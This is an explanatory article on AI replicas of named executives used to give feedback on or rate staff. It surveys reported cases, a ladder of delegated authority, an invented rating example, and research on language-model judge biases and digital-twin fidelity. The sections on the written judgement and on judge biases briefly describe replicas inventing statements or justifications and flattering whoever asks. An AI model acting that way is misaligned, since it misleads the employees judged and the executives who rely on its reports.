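# AI Replicas of Executives That Evaluate Staff: Fidelity, Legitimacy and Accountability

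## What an AI replica of an executive is and where companies use one

An AI replica of an executive is software that speaks or makes decisions as a specific, real executive. Replicas usually run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone gives the model things the executive has written and said, and instructs it to respond as the executive would. A replica may use only text, or it may also have a copy of the executive's voice or an animated copy of their face. Since about 2025, a handful of companies have let staff talk to replicas. Uber employees, for example, use one to get criticism of their presentations before the real chief executive sees them.

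The executive whom the replica copies is its principal, the term in law and economics for anyone on whose behalf an agent acts. Fidelity is how closely the replica's judgements match those the principal would make on the same cases. Legitimacy is workers' belief that whoever judges them has the right to do so and that they should heed the judgement. Workers may see an inaccurate replica as legitimate because it sounds right, or reject an accurate one because they think no machine should judge them.

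Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese company 01.AI and has an internal AI system named after him, told an investment conference in September 2026 that AI cannot bear responsibility. He argued that AI can help managers spot risks and sort evidence but that people must make the final judgement, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *零一万物李开复：AI没有办法承担责任* (2026).

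### What a replica is not

A replica is easy to confuse with a writing assistant, and the same software can serve as both. Jeremy Allaire is chief executive of Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital currency pegged to an ordinary one). He trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and used it to compose drafts. He then opened the system to his staff of more than 1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). An executive who sends out a draft has had the chance to read it and remove what he disagrees with, and by sending it he adopts it as his own. When an employee talks to the system directly, it answers in Allaire's manner, but he hasn't seen the answer.

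A generic AI manager is software that assigns or assesses work without imitating a particular person. A third of managers already use ordinary AI tools for feedback, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, and some companies may be letting such tools help decide promotions. An employee can check a generic tool's output against the facts and the company's criteria. A replica's output is also presented as what the executive would think, which can be false even when the advice is good. For example, a replica that gives an employee sensible notes on a budget proposal has still failed as a replica if the executive would have rejected the proposal outright.

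A recorded video avatar copies an executive's face and voice and delivers a script. Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, used one in April 2026 to present the bank's first-quarter results to analysts, and told them on the call that his AI clone had delivered the prepared remarks, Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish payments company Klarna, had earlier done much the same with an avatar that Entrepreneur found hard to tell from him. Eric Yuan of the video-calling company Zoom had his digital double deliver parts of an earnings call and then appeared in person for the questions, Quartz notes. Yuan's split between script and questions roughly matches the line between an avatar and a replica. A replica is a system that someone has trusted to answer unscripted questions, which requires judgement from the software that reading approved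 text does not.

### The known cases

AI clones of executives were a small trend by mid-2025. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Keith Rabois each had one. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) reported that companies were using clones on investor calls, in meetings and to chat with new employees about company culture. The transcription company Otter had a prototype meant to take part in meetings. Otter's chief executive, Sam Liang, has been training a "Sam-bot" on thousands of hours of his meetings to handle the roughly 90% of meeting content he considers routine.

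Klarna has one of the earlier replicas aimed at staff. David Sandström, the chief marketing officer, had cut budgets and expected his team to be angry, so he set up a phone line where employees could complain to an AI version of his voice. He designed it to be agreeable and quick to apologise and take the blame. He called it a "venting machine" in a webinar run by the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which HR Grapevine's *Clone wars* (2026) covered in May 2026. The line is older than that coverage, since Entrepreneur reports that it helped inspire a hotline, opened in June 2025, on which Klarna's customers talk to a clone of Siemiatkowski. Sandström's replica did not evaluate staff.

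At Uber, staff took the initiative. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that some teams had built a "Dara AI" and rehearsed presentations with it before giving them to him. Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that slide decks had been "beautifully honed" by the time they reached him. Staff use the system to learn what he might question, where he might press for clarity and which ideas he would put first. Khosrowshahi heard about it from a team member, so his description is second-hand. It also follows that he did not set the system up or, as far as he has said, approve what it tells people in his name. Harvard Business School uses the same idea in an online course, where students practise pitches on AI avatars of their professors, but the school itself runs those avatars.

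Meta's project is the most ambitious and the least certain. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was developing a photorealistic animated character of its founder (carried by The Irish Times as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*, 2026). The training material included his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on company strategy, and Zuckerberg was helping to train and test the character himself. According to a single anonymous source, the character "could offer conversation and feedback to employees", but "feedback" might mean comments on a person's work or only a reply to what the person has just said. The project was at an early stage, and Meta was struggling with the computing power needed for a realistic character to respond without a lag.

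Meta does not appear to have announced a launch since. Meanwhile, its wider plan to overhaul its workforce with AI unravelled after employees rebelled and the technology disappointed, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an August 2026 article on the news site bdnews24.com based on internal documents. The article is not direct evidence about the Zuckerberg character, though employees would have been sceptical of a replica of the founder.

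The Financial Times distinguished the character from a second Meta project, a "CEO agent" that works for Zuckerberg, for instance by fetching information quickly. Kai-Fu Lee's system at 01.AI, "Kaifu AI", resembles the agent more than the character. According to *21世纪最伟大的CEO，会是一个AI吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Lee asks it which of some 400 meetings in the past two days contained something he ought to know, and where there were arguments he took no part in. On this description, Kaifu AI is a replica mostly in name, because Lee himself uses it to learn about his staff. The essay adds that the company has also built a "commitment ledger" that tracks what each manager has promised and whether the manager has delivered. The ledger comes closer to a performance record than anything at Circle, Uber or Klarna.

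### A ladder of delegated authority

These systems differ most in delegated authority, meaning what the replica may do in the principal's name. The Huxiu essay, by the journalist Qin Shuo, imagines three stages. The AI starts as the chief executive's assistant, then becomes an authorised double that attends meetings and answers questions, and at last does the judging and deciding while the human keeps a ceremonial role. For the evaluation of staff these steps are too big, since nearly everything of interest happens between answering a question and running the company. A finer ladder has five rungs:

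1. The replica answers questions about what the principal thinks or wants.
2. It gives informal feedback on a piece of work, and nothing goes on file.
3. It drafts a rating or a written review, which a person edits and signs.
4. It recommends an outcome, such as a raise, a promotion or a warning, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. It decides, and the outcome takes effect without a person choosing it.

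The largest step is from the second rung, informal feedback, to the third, draft ratings. An employee can ignore informal feedback from a replica, but a draft rating is written before any human has formed a view, so whoever signs it starts from the replica's opinion. Legislators have focused mainly on the upper rungs, as in California's SB 947.

| System | Place on the ladder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
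| Customers Bank's avatar | Off the ladder | Delivered a script to analysts |
| Klarna's venting line | First rung at most | Heard complaints and apologised |
| Circle's "Jeremy Allaire skill" | First rung, perhaps second | Staff consult it before they go to Allaire |
| Uber's Dara AI | Second rung | Critiques rehearsed presentations |
| Meta's Zuckerberg character | Second rung, if Meta builds it as reported | "Conversation and feedback" |
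| 01.AI's Kaifu AI | Off the ladder | Briefs Lee; a separate ledger tracks managers' promises |

No publicly reported replica of a named executive had reached the third rung by December 2026. None is known to have drafted a formal rating or played a part in decisions about pay or discipline, though a company could use one this way without announcing it. Managers already write reviews with the help of ordinary AI tools that don't imitate anyone, but the reported replicas of executives have been used only for conversation and rehearsal.

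The second rung can also do harm. Suppose an Uber team shows Dara AI a proposal, gets a cold response and drops the idea without Khosrowshahi ever hearing of it. A judgement made in his name has ended the proposal, although there is no rating and no one has exercised any authority. If the replica misjudged what he would think, neither he nor the team will find out. Circle's arrangement carries a milder form of this risk, because Allaire describes people trying things out on the replica "before they actually, you know, bring something to me".

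### Why companies want them, and the first objections

The reason executives give most readily for using a replica is that it can reach more people than they can. Allaire's replica can meet with more than 1,000 people, which he cannot do himself. At Meta, the hope was that a replica would make the company's roughly 79,000 employees feel more connected to the founder. Replicas can also address staff in other languages. A marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi used an avatar to speak to the sales team in Tokyo in Japanese.

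Another reason to use a replica is to save the executive's time. Quartz cites a Harvard Business School study in which 27 chief executives spent nearly three-quarters of their working time in meetings, calls and other interactions. A replica that handled the predictable interactions would free hours for decisions that need the executive. Employees may also save time, since they need not wait for a meeting to get simple feedback, such as that a slide is unclear.

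Commentators make the argument for consistency more than companies do. Qin imagines an AI chief executive that is fair and whose leadership never varies in quality, and contrasts it with human leaders who bend decisions for friends or private gain. This consistency would be a real advantage in evaluating staff, if it held. But a faithful replica of an executive who plays favourites will play favourites too, and removing the favouritism would make the replica less faithful.

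But many people want the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double and found that "They actually want to meet me." Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words of his own material and thought the result was like magic, but it didn't catch on (*Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me*, The Star, 2026). These doubles were for students and business contacts, not employees being evaluated. The same article also gives a counterexample. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky has a double that holds about 100 conversations a day, probably mostly with people who couldn't have reached him anyway. Perhaps people welcome a double when the alternative is nothing, but not when they expected the real person. If so, doubles are a bad fit for performance reviews,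 because most employees expect a human to have looked at their work.

Surveys offer indirect support. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Quartz cites, only 15% of Americans were willing to work for a direct supervisor that was an AI program. The question was about AI supervisors in general, and respondents might feel differently about a copy of a manager they already know and like. When researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Emory asked workers what they wanted from a boss, human or AI, their answers concerned recognition more than efficiency.

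Klarna's venting line raises a different worry, that a replica can keep staff away from the person it copies. Sandström said of his motive, "I just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore." He told his staff to call the number and "get it out of the system", so that meetings could be about the future. The replica is designed to apologise, but its apologies don't commit the executive to anything. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski Clones Voice for Customer Service Hotline* quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that complaints left on the customers' hotline go to "the right people internally in real time for them to fix".

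Quartz also argues that any trust workers place in a replica comes from their trust in the executive behind it, and that they stop believing the replica once it says something the real executive never would. They may then trust the executive less too. If Quartz is right, a replica's standing with staff depends heavily on its fidelity, and one conspicuous mistake could destroy more trust than many accurate answers had built.

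## How a replica arrives at a judgement on an employee

To judge an employee, a replica needs a record of the executive, a way of imitating that person, evidence about the employee and a standard to rate her against. It then drafts its judgement, which someone may check before the employee reads it. A mistake at any step usually affects the rating.

This section follows an invented example through each step. Helen Brandt is chief executive of a software company, and Nadia, who runs regional sales, reports to her. Nadia's target for the quarter was twelve new contracts. She signed eight, because she spent three weeks helping the support team keep a large customer that was about to leave. At the end of a phone call, Brandt had asked her to do this and told her not to worry about the target, but nobody wrote that down. The company has Brandt's replica draft quarterly ratings, which puts it on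 the third rung of the ladder, one above any replica known from public reports. Ratings run from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), and Brandt herself would give Nadia a 4.

### The principal's record

Builders start by collecting what the executive has said and written. A trade guide, People Managing People's *Clone Your C-Suite with ChatGPT*, recommends 50 to 100 samples per executive, such as emails and presentations, along with meeting transcripts that show how the person makes decisions. At the Society for Human Resource Management, Alex Alonso used emails and public appearances to build a chatbot version of his chief executive, Johnny Taylor Jr. Eadiccico's *Want to get ahead?* reports that Alonso gets the chatbot's feedback on ideas before he takes them to Taylor, and that he calls the results a "work in progress". Zoom's executives are collecting more private material, and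 one of them told Raconteur that he always has his AI companion turned on, "across my messages, video, phone and chat".

Public material is easy to get, but it can be a poor guide to how an executive treats staff. Because investors are listening, Brandt says in speeches that her company always hits its numbers. In private she often forgives a missed target when the reason is good. A replica that relies on the speeches will be stricter than she is. Her emails would help, but executives often handle delicate matters by phone or in person to avoid leaving a record.

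Past reviews are the most relevant documents, but there are few of them. If Brandt reviews eight people once a year, she needs four years to write 32 reviews. By then the oldest ones reflect an earlier strategy. Suppose Brandt used to care most about new contracts and this year cares more about keeping customers. Most of her reviews will still praise people for signing contracts, and the replica will follow the majority unless someone removes the old reviews or tells it to give recent ones more weight.

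The consultancy ESW, which builds such systems, recommends that the executive approve everything that goes into the replica. *ESW Publishes Guidance on Executive AI Digital Twins* (IT Business Net, 2026) lists these inputs as company documents, past decisions with the reason for each, and decision criteria in plain writing. Brandt's review would catch some outdated material. She would also have to write down that she sometimes waives targets, which she may not want to do in a document her staff can consult.

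### Copying the executive

The simplest way to copy someone is to put instructions and examples in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. Commercial tools make this easy. The Straits Times reports that Allaire built his replica with Anthropic's Claude, and that start-ups such as Delphi turn a client's content and instructions into a chatbot. A prompt for Brandt's replica might describe her as direct and loyal to customers, and include five of her reviews. The model will pick up her tone from these. But if all five reviews are of people who met their targets, they won't show what she does when someone misses one.

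Builders can also use retrieval, in which software searches an archive for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. The results depend on how the question describes the case. If Nadia's file contains "8 of 12 contracts", the search will return Brandt's remarks about missed targets but not her note praising an engineer who dropped his own project to help a colleague, because nothing in Nadia's file resembles that note.

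A third method is further training, which adjusts the model's internal settings until its answers resemble the executive's. Training can capture habits nobody has put into words, but it needs more examples than most executives have produced. A trained model is also harder to correct. It keeps what it learned from an outdated memo until someone trains it again, whereas deleting the memo from an archive takes effect at once.

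Where the record doesn't cover a question, the replica's judgement depends on the underlying model's tendencies. A commentary in City AM warns that feedback from cloned leaders may reflect the model's biases and not what the leaders intend. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian student essays and found a gap of 219 points out of 1,000 between the most lenient and the harshest. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. Both versions are now out of date, and neither was imitating anyone. But updating the model under Brandt's replica could lower everyone's ratings in the same way, even if Brandt's views hadn't changed.

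### The evidence about the employee

Employers can give a replica a lot of data about an employee. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that AI tools now combine survey comments, metadata, chats and behaviour in a single view.

| What the replica receives | Draft rating | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | 2 | She signed 8 of 12 contracts |
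| Sales figures and the support team's messages | 3 | She missed the target but helped with a customer |
| All of this and a note of Brandt's phone call | 4 | She did what Brandt asked, and the customer stayed |

The support team's messages show that Nadia helped, but not that Brandt had asked her to. A reader who didn't know about the phone call could take her three weeks with the team for generosity or for poor judgement about her own job. More messages wouldn't settle this, so someone has to ask Nadia or Brandt. The replica can't check Nadia's account, and an employee could claim a call that never took place, but Brandt would know whether it did.

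Cases like Nadia's may be common. Zackrison (2026), in *When AI makes your best employee look average on paper*, argues that when two people have the same role, a company may be more reluctant to lose the one with the worse numbers.

### The rating standard

A rating standard turns the evidence into a number. Suppose the company's rule is that anyone below 75% of target gets a 2. Nadia reached 67%, so the replica correctly applies the rule and gives her a 2. Language models are good at this kind of task. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same noisy but objective data on workers' output that human raters had seen in an earlier experiment. The model's ratings were far more accurate, and unlike the human raters, it was not too generous when a worker's bonus depended on the rating. This accuracy does little to help Nadia, because the number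 of contracts she signed is a poor measure of her work that quarter, and Brandt would have waived the rule.

The company could instead ask for a rating of "overall contribution". With a standard this vague, models avoid low ratings, much as human managers do. When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, about 60% got the middle rating. They then told it to give the lowest rating to the worst 20%, and it gave that rating to 0.2%. Rating five executives at a time raised the figure only to 0.8%. On this evidence, Nadia and a colleague who had done nothing notable would probably both get a 3.

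Models can underuse high scores too. On a five-level scale for writing traits such as grammar and cohesion, human raters used the top two levels for about a quarter of their ratings. Five of the automated judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used them for at most 9.3% of any trait's scores, and another, Decider Score, used them for 10.8% of its scores overall. Researchers call this narrowing of the range "compression". But Sunkavalli found clear compression on only two of four sets of English essays, with none on the third and the opposite on the fourth. If Brandt's replica compresses its ratings, the employees she would rate 4 or 5 lose most.

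One remedy is calibration, in which the company compares the model's scores with a person's for the same work and corrects for the difference. In Sunkavalli's tests, calibrating on 30 human-scored essays worked nearly as well as calibrating on 100. Brandt's four years of reviews would just reach 30. But even with 100 essays, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160, because calibration can correct a model that is too harsh overall but not its disagreements with the human scorer about particular essays.

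### The written judgement

The replica then explains the rating in Brandt's voice, and it may make things up. It might write that she was disappointed after a talk with the employee in May that never took place. In 2025, Axios listed invented statements among the risks of executives' digital doubles.

Invented reasons are harder to spot than invented facts. A model that has to justify a rating of 2 will write a fluent justification whether or not those reasons led to the rating. If the form asks for the rating first, the model produces it before writing the explanation. If the draft says that Nadia "lost sight of her priorities", she will conclude that Brandt considered her work for the support team and dismissed it, when the replica had only the sales figures.

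The wording of a request also affects the judgement, because language models tend to agree with the person asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A manager who asks the replica whether Nadia had a weak quarter may get a harsher draft than one who asks for a rating. If Nadia asks the same replica whether she was right to help, she may get warm approval.

The closest measurements of whether other people's opinions sway a model are only partly reassuring. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told models that most people preferred the worse of two answers. This hardly affected current general-purpose models, but it swayed five of the eight "decision models" they tested, which are cheaper systems that pick from fixed options and write no text. The paper also cites an experiment in which adding an observer's opinion reversed 12.1%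 of one decision model's choices. A boss's opinion of an employee might influence a model more than a claim about what most people prefer.

### Biases in how language models judge work

Researchers have extensively tested language models as judges of essays, résumés and other models' answers, but do not appear to have tested a replica of a named executive in the same way. A replica runs on the same kind of model, so it is likely to share the biases found in those tests unless its builders correct them.

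The models can be good judges when the work is fully written down. *From Text to Insight* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2026) compared models' and people's ratings of 744 pieces of knowledge work. The best models' ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of expert panels, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of ordinary human evaluators. A replica might therefore assess Nadia's sales proposal better than a busy manager would, but her three weeks with the support team left no such document to assess.

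Some well-known biases have nearly disappeared from recent general-purpose models. Older models often changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Lukassen and colleagues found that, beyond what chance would produce, a swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 general-purpose models, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two older models. All eight decision models still showed the bias, so a company that chooses one to save money may reintroduce it.

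The length of an answer affects a model's judgement less than it did, though the studies disagree about how much. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025, of which three favoured longer answers and one favoured shorter ones. The current models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower marks. Padding a self-assessment is now more likely to hurt an employee's evaluation than to help it.

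Style and tone can still bias a model's judgement. Soumik showed models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, and four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with versions rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the tone also swayed current general-purpose models. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, which would explain part of the drop. Still, if Nadia writes angrily about how the customer nearly left, her account may count for less than a calm one with the same facts.

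Models also prefer text written by AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found a similar pattern in education, where a model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did and rated AI-written feedback higher.

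Differences by group are smaller and less consistent. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories. Five older models estimated salaries that were about 1% to 3% higher for the men on average. Part of the gap came from names and pronouns, and much of it came from adjectives, with higher estimates for "decisive" than for "empathetic". This could affect Nadia, because a colleague could truthfully say either that she supported the support team or that she took charge of saving the customer. The gap also grew or shrank when the researchers told a model to act as a senior HR expert instead of an ordinary recruiter, so giving a model an executive's personality might change it too.

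Other studies show why one test for bias isn't enough. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for her. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no average difference between demographic groups in a model's scores for freelancers, but the model weighted qualities such as experience differently depending on the group. A company that compared only average ratings for men and women would miss this difference in weighting.

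### Release or approval

A replica's draft may go straight to the employee or wait for a person's approval. If Brandt reads Nadia's draft, she will probably remember the phone call and change the 2 to a 4. If another manager signs it, or Brandt has 200 drafts to get through, the 2 may go uncorrected. According to IT Business Net, ESW suggests that executives regularly mark their replica's past answers as right, partly right or wrong. That would improve later drafts, but it would come too late to change Nadia's.

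Editing can also make a rating worse. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm's score. Concern for workplace relationships influenced their ratings and reintroduced the bias that the algorithm was meant to remove. Unless Brandt writes down why she raised Nadia's rating, nobody else can tell whether she corrected a mistake or did a favour.

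An error that survives approval can affect later decisions about the employee. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, points out in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* that decisions on pay, promotion and layoffs draw on performance reviews, so if a review is biased, each of these decisions "inherits that bias".

### Why employees may start writing for the machine

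Employees adapt to whoever evaluates them, and a replica is easier to study than an executive. Uber's staff already use Dara AI "to tune their prep", according to Khosrowshahi, quoted in HR Grapevine. This is mostly harmless while Khosrowshahi himself still judges the presentation. If the replica also gave the rating, an employee could keep resubmitting her self-assessment with small changes in wording until the rating went up, which a human boss wouldn't tolerate for long.

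Employees can use these biases to decide what to change in their self-assessments. Bullet points and a calm tone may help, as may having the company's own AI model write the text. None of this improves the work, but employees who refuse to do it may fall behind colleagues who do. Once everyone does it, the self-assessments will read alike, and the replica will have less evidence for distinguishing good work from bad.

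People may also change the work itself. Human Resources Director cites Amazon's failed leaderboard for AI tokens, the units in which AI companies measure usage, as a warning against rewarding volume over value. Nadia learns from a score of 2 that only recorded work counts. The next time Brandt phones for help with a customer, Nadia may ask for the request in writing, or say she has a target to meet.

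## How closely replicas match the decisions of the people they copy

In the invented example, the replica used only the sales figures and rated Nadia 2, where Brandt would have given her a 4. Nobody knows how often real replicas miss by that much, because no published study appears to have compared a replica's ratings of staff with the executive's own. The closest evidence comes from research on digital twins, which here means language models that are each given detailed information about one real person and answer questions as that person would. Researchers ask the person the same questions and compare the answers. Most of the people were ordinary Americans filling in surveys, and few of the questions were about work.

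Published results seem to contradict each other. By one measure, twins predict people's answers almost 90% as well as the people themselves do when asked again, but by another, the twins' answers are only weakly related to the people's. Both results come from twins of the same group of Americans, though on different questions.

### Four measures of fidelity

The most common measure is accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

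The mean absolute deviation is the average gap between the replica's answer and the person's, regardless of which is higher. The range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the replica gives Nadia a 2 when Brandt would give her a 4, the deviation is 2, so the accuracy for her case is 1 − 2/4, or 0.50. This scoring is generous. A replica that rates everybody 3 always scores at least 0.50, because no rating on the scale is more than two points from 3.

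People are also inconsistent. Brandt might rate the same file 4 today and 3 in two weeks, and it would be unfair to expect a copy to match her better than she matches herself. Researchers therefore often divide by the person's test–retest consistency, which is how closely her answers agree when they ask her again:

relative accuracy = copy's accuracy ÷ person's test–retest consistency

If Brandt's consistency were 0.80, a replica with an accuracy of 0.72 would have a relative accuracy of 0.90.

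Correlation measures whether the copy puts people in the right order:

r = covariance of the two sets of ratings ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores how harsh either rater is. Suppose Brandt rates three employees 2, 3 and 4. A replica that rates them 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect correlation of 1 but an accuracy of only 0.75. A replica that gives all three a 3 has a higher accuracy, 0.83, though it doesn't separate the best employee from the worst. A company that uses the ratings to divide a bonus pool needs the replica to rank employees correctly. If it also dismisses anyone rated 1, the ratings themselves have to be right too.

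The last measure concerns exact agreement, which can be high for a bad reason. Suppose Brandt gives "meets expectations" to 70% of her staff, "below" to 15% and "above" to 15%. A replica that answers "meets expectations" every time, without reading anything, agrees with her 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

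Multiplying the two raters' shares for each rating and adding the results gives chance agreement. This replica uses "meets expectations" 100% of the time and Brandt uses it 70%, so that rating contributes 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70. The other two ratings add nothing because the replica never uses them. Observed agreement is also 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.

Now take a replica that also agrees with Brandt 70% of the time but hands out the three ratings in the same proportions as she does. Chance agreement is 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535, and kappa is 0.165 ÷ 0.465, or about 0.35. A vendor could truthfully advertise both replicas as agreeing with the boss 70% of the time, but only the one with the higher kappa knows anything about individual employees. (Ordinary kappa treats a 2 in place of a 4 as no worse than a 3 in place of a 4. A weighted version penalises bigger gaps more.)

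### What the main studies found

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played economic games for real money, and they repeated these tests two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the team gave the interviews and surveys to Claude Opus 5.5 and had it predict each participant's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model couldn't see the answer it was predicting.

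The twins chose the participant's exact answer 72.8% of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and race, were right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most popular answer. Using the interviews and surveys therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most popular answer and matching participants as well as they matched themselves.

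In the economic games, players decide how much money to share with other people or entrust to them. The best-informed twins predicted these decisions no better than assuming that everyone would play like the average participant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the twins and 0.28 for that assumption. The twins' choices were too close to whatever would earn the player the most. These games are probably the part of the study most like a boss's decision about someone else's pay.

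For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then tested AI twins of the participants on 17 held-back tasks, mostly classic experiments on errors of judgement. The twins matched the participants' answers with 71.7% accuracy. The participants' consistency with their own answers was 81.7%, so the twins' relative accuracy was about 88%.

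One of these tasks resembles staff evaluation. Participants judged a doctor's decision to operate and rated it more favourably when told that the operation had succeeded. The twins approved of the decision either way. Many bosses probably also give people credit for lucky results, and a replica may not copy this habit.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, gave the twins a harder test. It compared their answers with those of 1,784 returning participants in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from sharing news articles to hiring algorithms. The full twins, which had all of a person's earlier answers, scored 0.748 for accuracy. The same model scored 0.746 with demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored 0.734 with no personal data, and random answers scored 0.629.

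The correlation across participants averaged 0.197 for the full twins, 0.145 for twins given only demographics, and 0.080 for twins given no personal data. The personal answers helped tell people apart, but only a little. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

| Study | What counts as correct | Random answers | Little or no personal data | Full twin | Same person, asked again |
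|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Exact match | 35% | 60.4% (demographics) | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | Closeness | 59.2% | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness | 62.9% | 73.4% (none), 74.6% (demographics) | 74.8% | – |

### Why the headline figures look so different

Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency raises every score, including the score for guessing. In *Twin-2K-500*, random answers have a relative accuracy of 72%, so the twins' 88% is only a little over halfway from random answers to the participants' own consistency.

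The scoring rules also differ. Park and colleagues gave credit on the General Social Survey only for exact answers, while the other two teams gave partial credit for near misses. Random answers therefore score 35% in Park's study and about 60% in the others, so 72.8% in Park's study is a better result than 74.8% in the last.

Correlations can also be calculated in two ways. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. They point out that Park's team reported much higher correlations by taking one person at a time and comparing across questions. High correlations are easier to get this way because nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others. Even without any information about a woman, a twin can predict that she thinks of herself as more honest than lazy. In the latest version of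 Park's study, twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 with participants' personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as for giving everyone the average score.

The same problem arises when testing a replica of a boss. Brandt's replica rates many employees on behalf of one person, and its ratings will correlate with hers partly because both sets of ratings reflect who missed the target. Any competent model would achieve that much correlation without imitating her.

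The test questions also differed in how close they were to what the twins already knew. Park's team removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but by their own count the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough to infer the answer to about four in ten. Peng's team used new studies, many with material new to both the twins and the underlying model. A replica that judges the kind of case its principal often talks about is in a similar position to Park's twins. For a new kind of case, Peng's 19 studies are probably the better guide.

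### Copies that are right on average and wrong about individuals

A twin can reproduce how a group behaves and still predict almost nothing about the individuals in it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines statistical substitutability, meaning how far twins' answers can replace some of the human answers in a study without making its result less reliable. The paper reanalyses 12 experiments from *Twin-2K-500*. In one of them, describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. The twins did well on this average effect, but among participants who had read the same wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003.

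The median correlation of this kind across the experiments was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260. Twins can reduce the statistical noise in a result by at most roughly the square of the correlation, which is less than 7% even in the best case. That isn't enough to make up for a 10% shortfall in participants.

These experiments were a hard test because a personality profile reveals little about how someone will react to a change in wording. Wang and colleagues therefore added an easier one, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how the other party saw them. Knowing a person's party should help a lot in predicting their answers, but the best model's average correlation was only 0.222.

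A replica could fail in the same way. It might match the average rating Brandt would give the sales department but not predict which salespeople she would rate highest. A company that compares only the averages won't notice the error.

Twins also give less extreme answers than people. In the 19 studies, their answers varied less on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same reduced variation with six other models on the *Twin-2K-500* tasks. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and most correlations on single questions were below 0.30.

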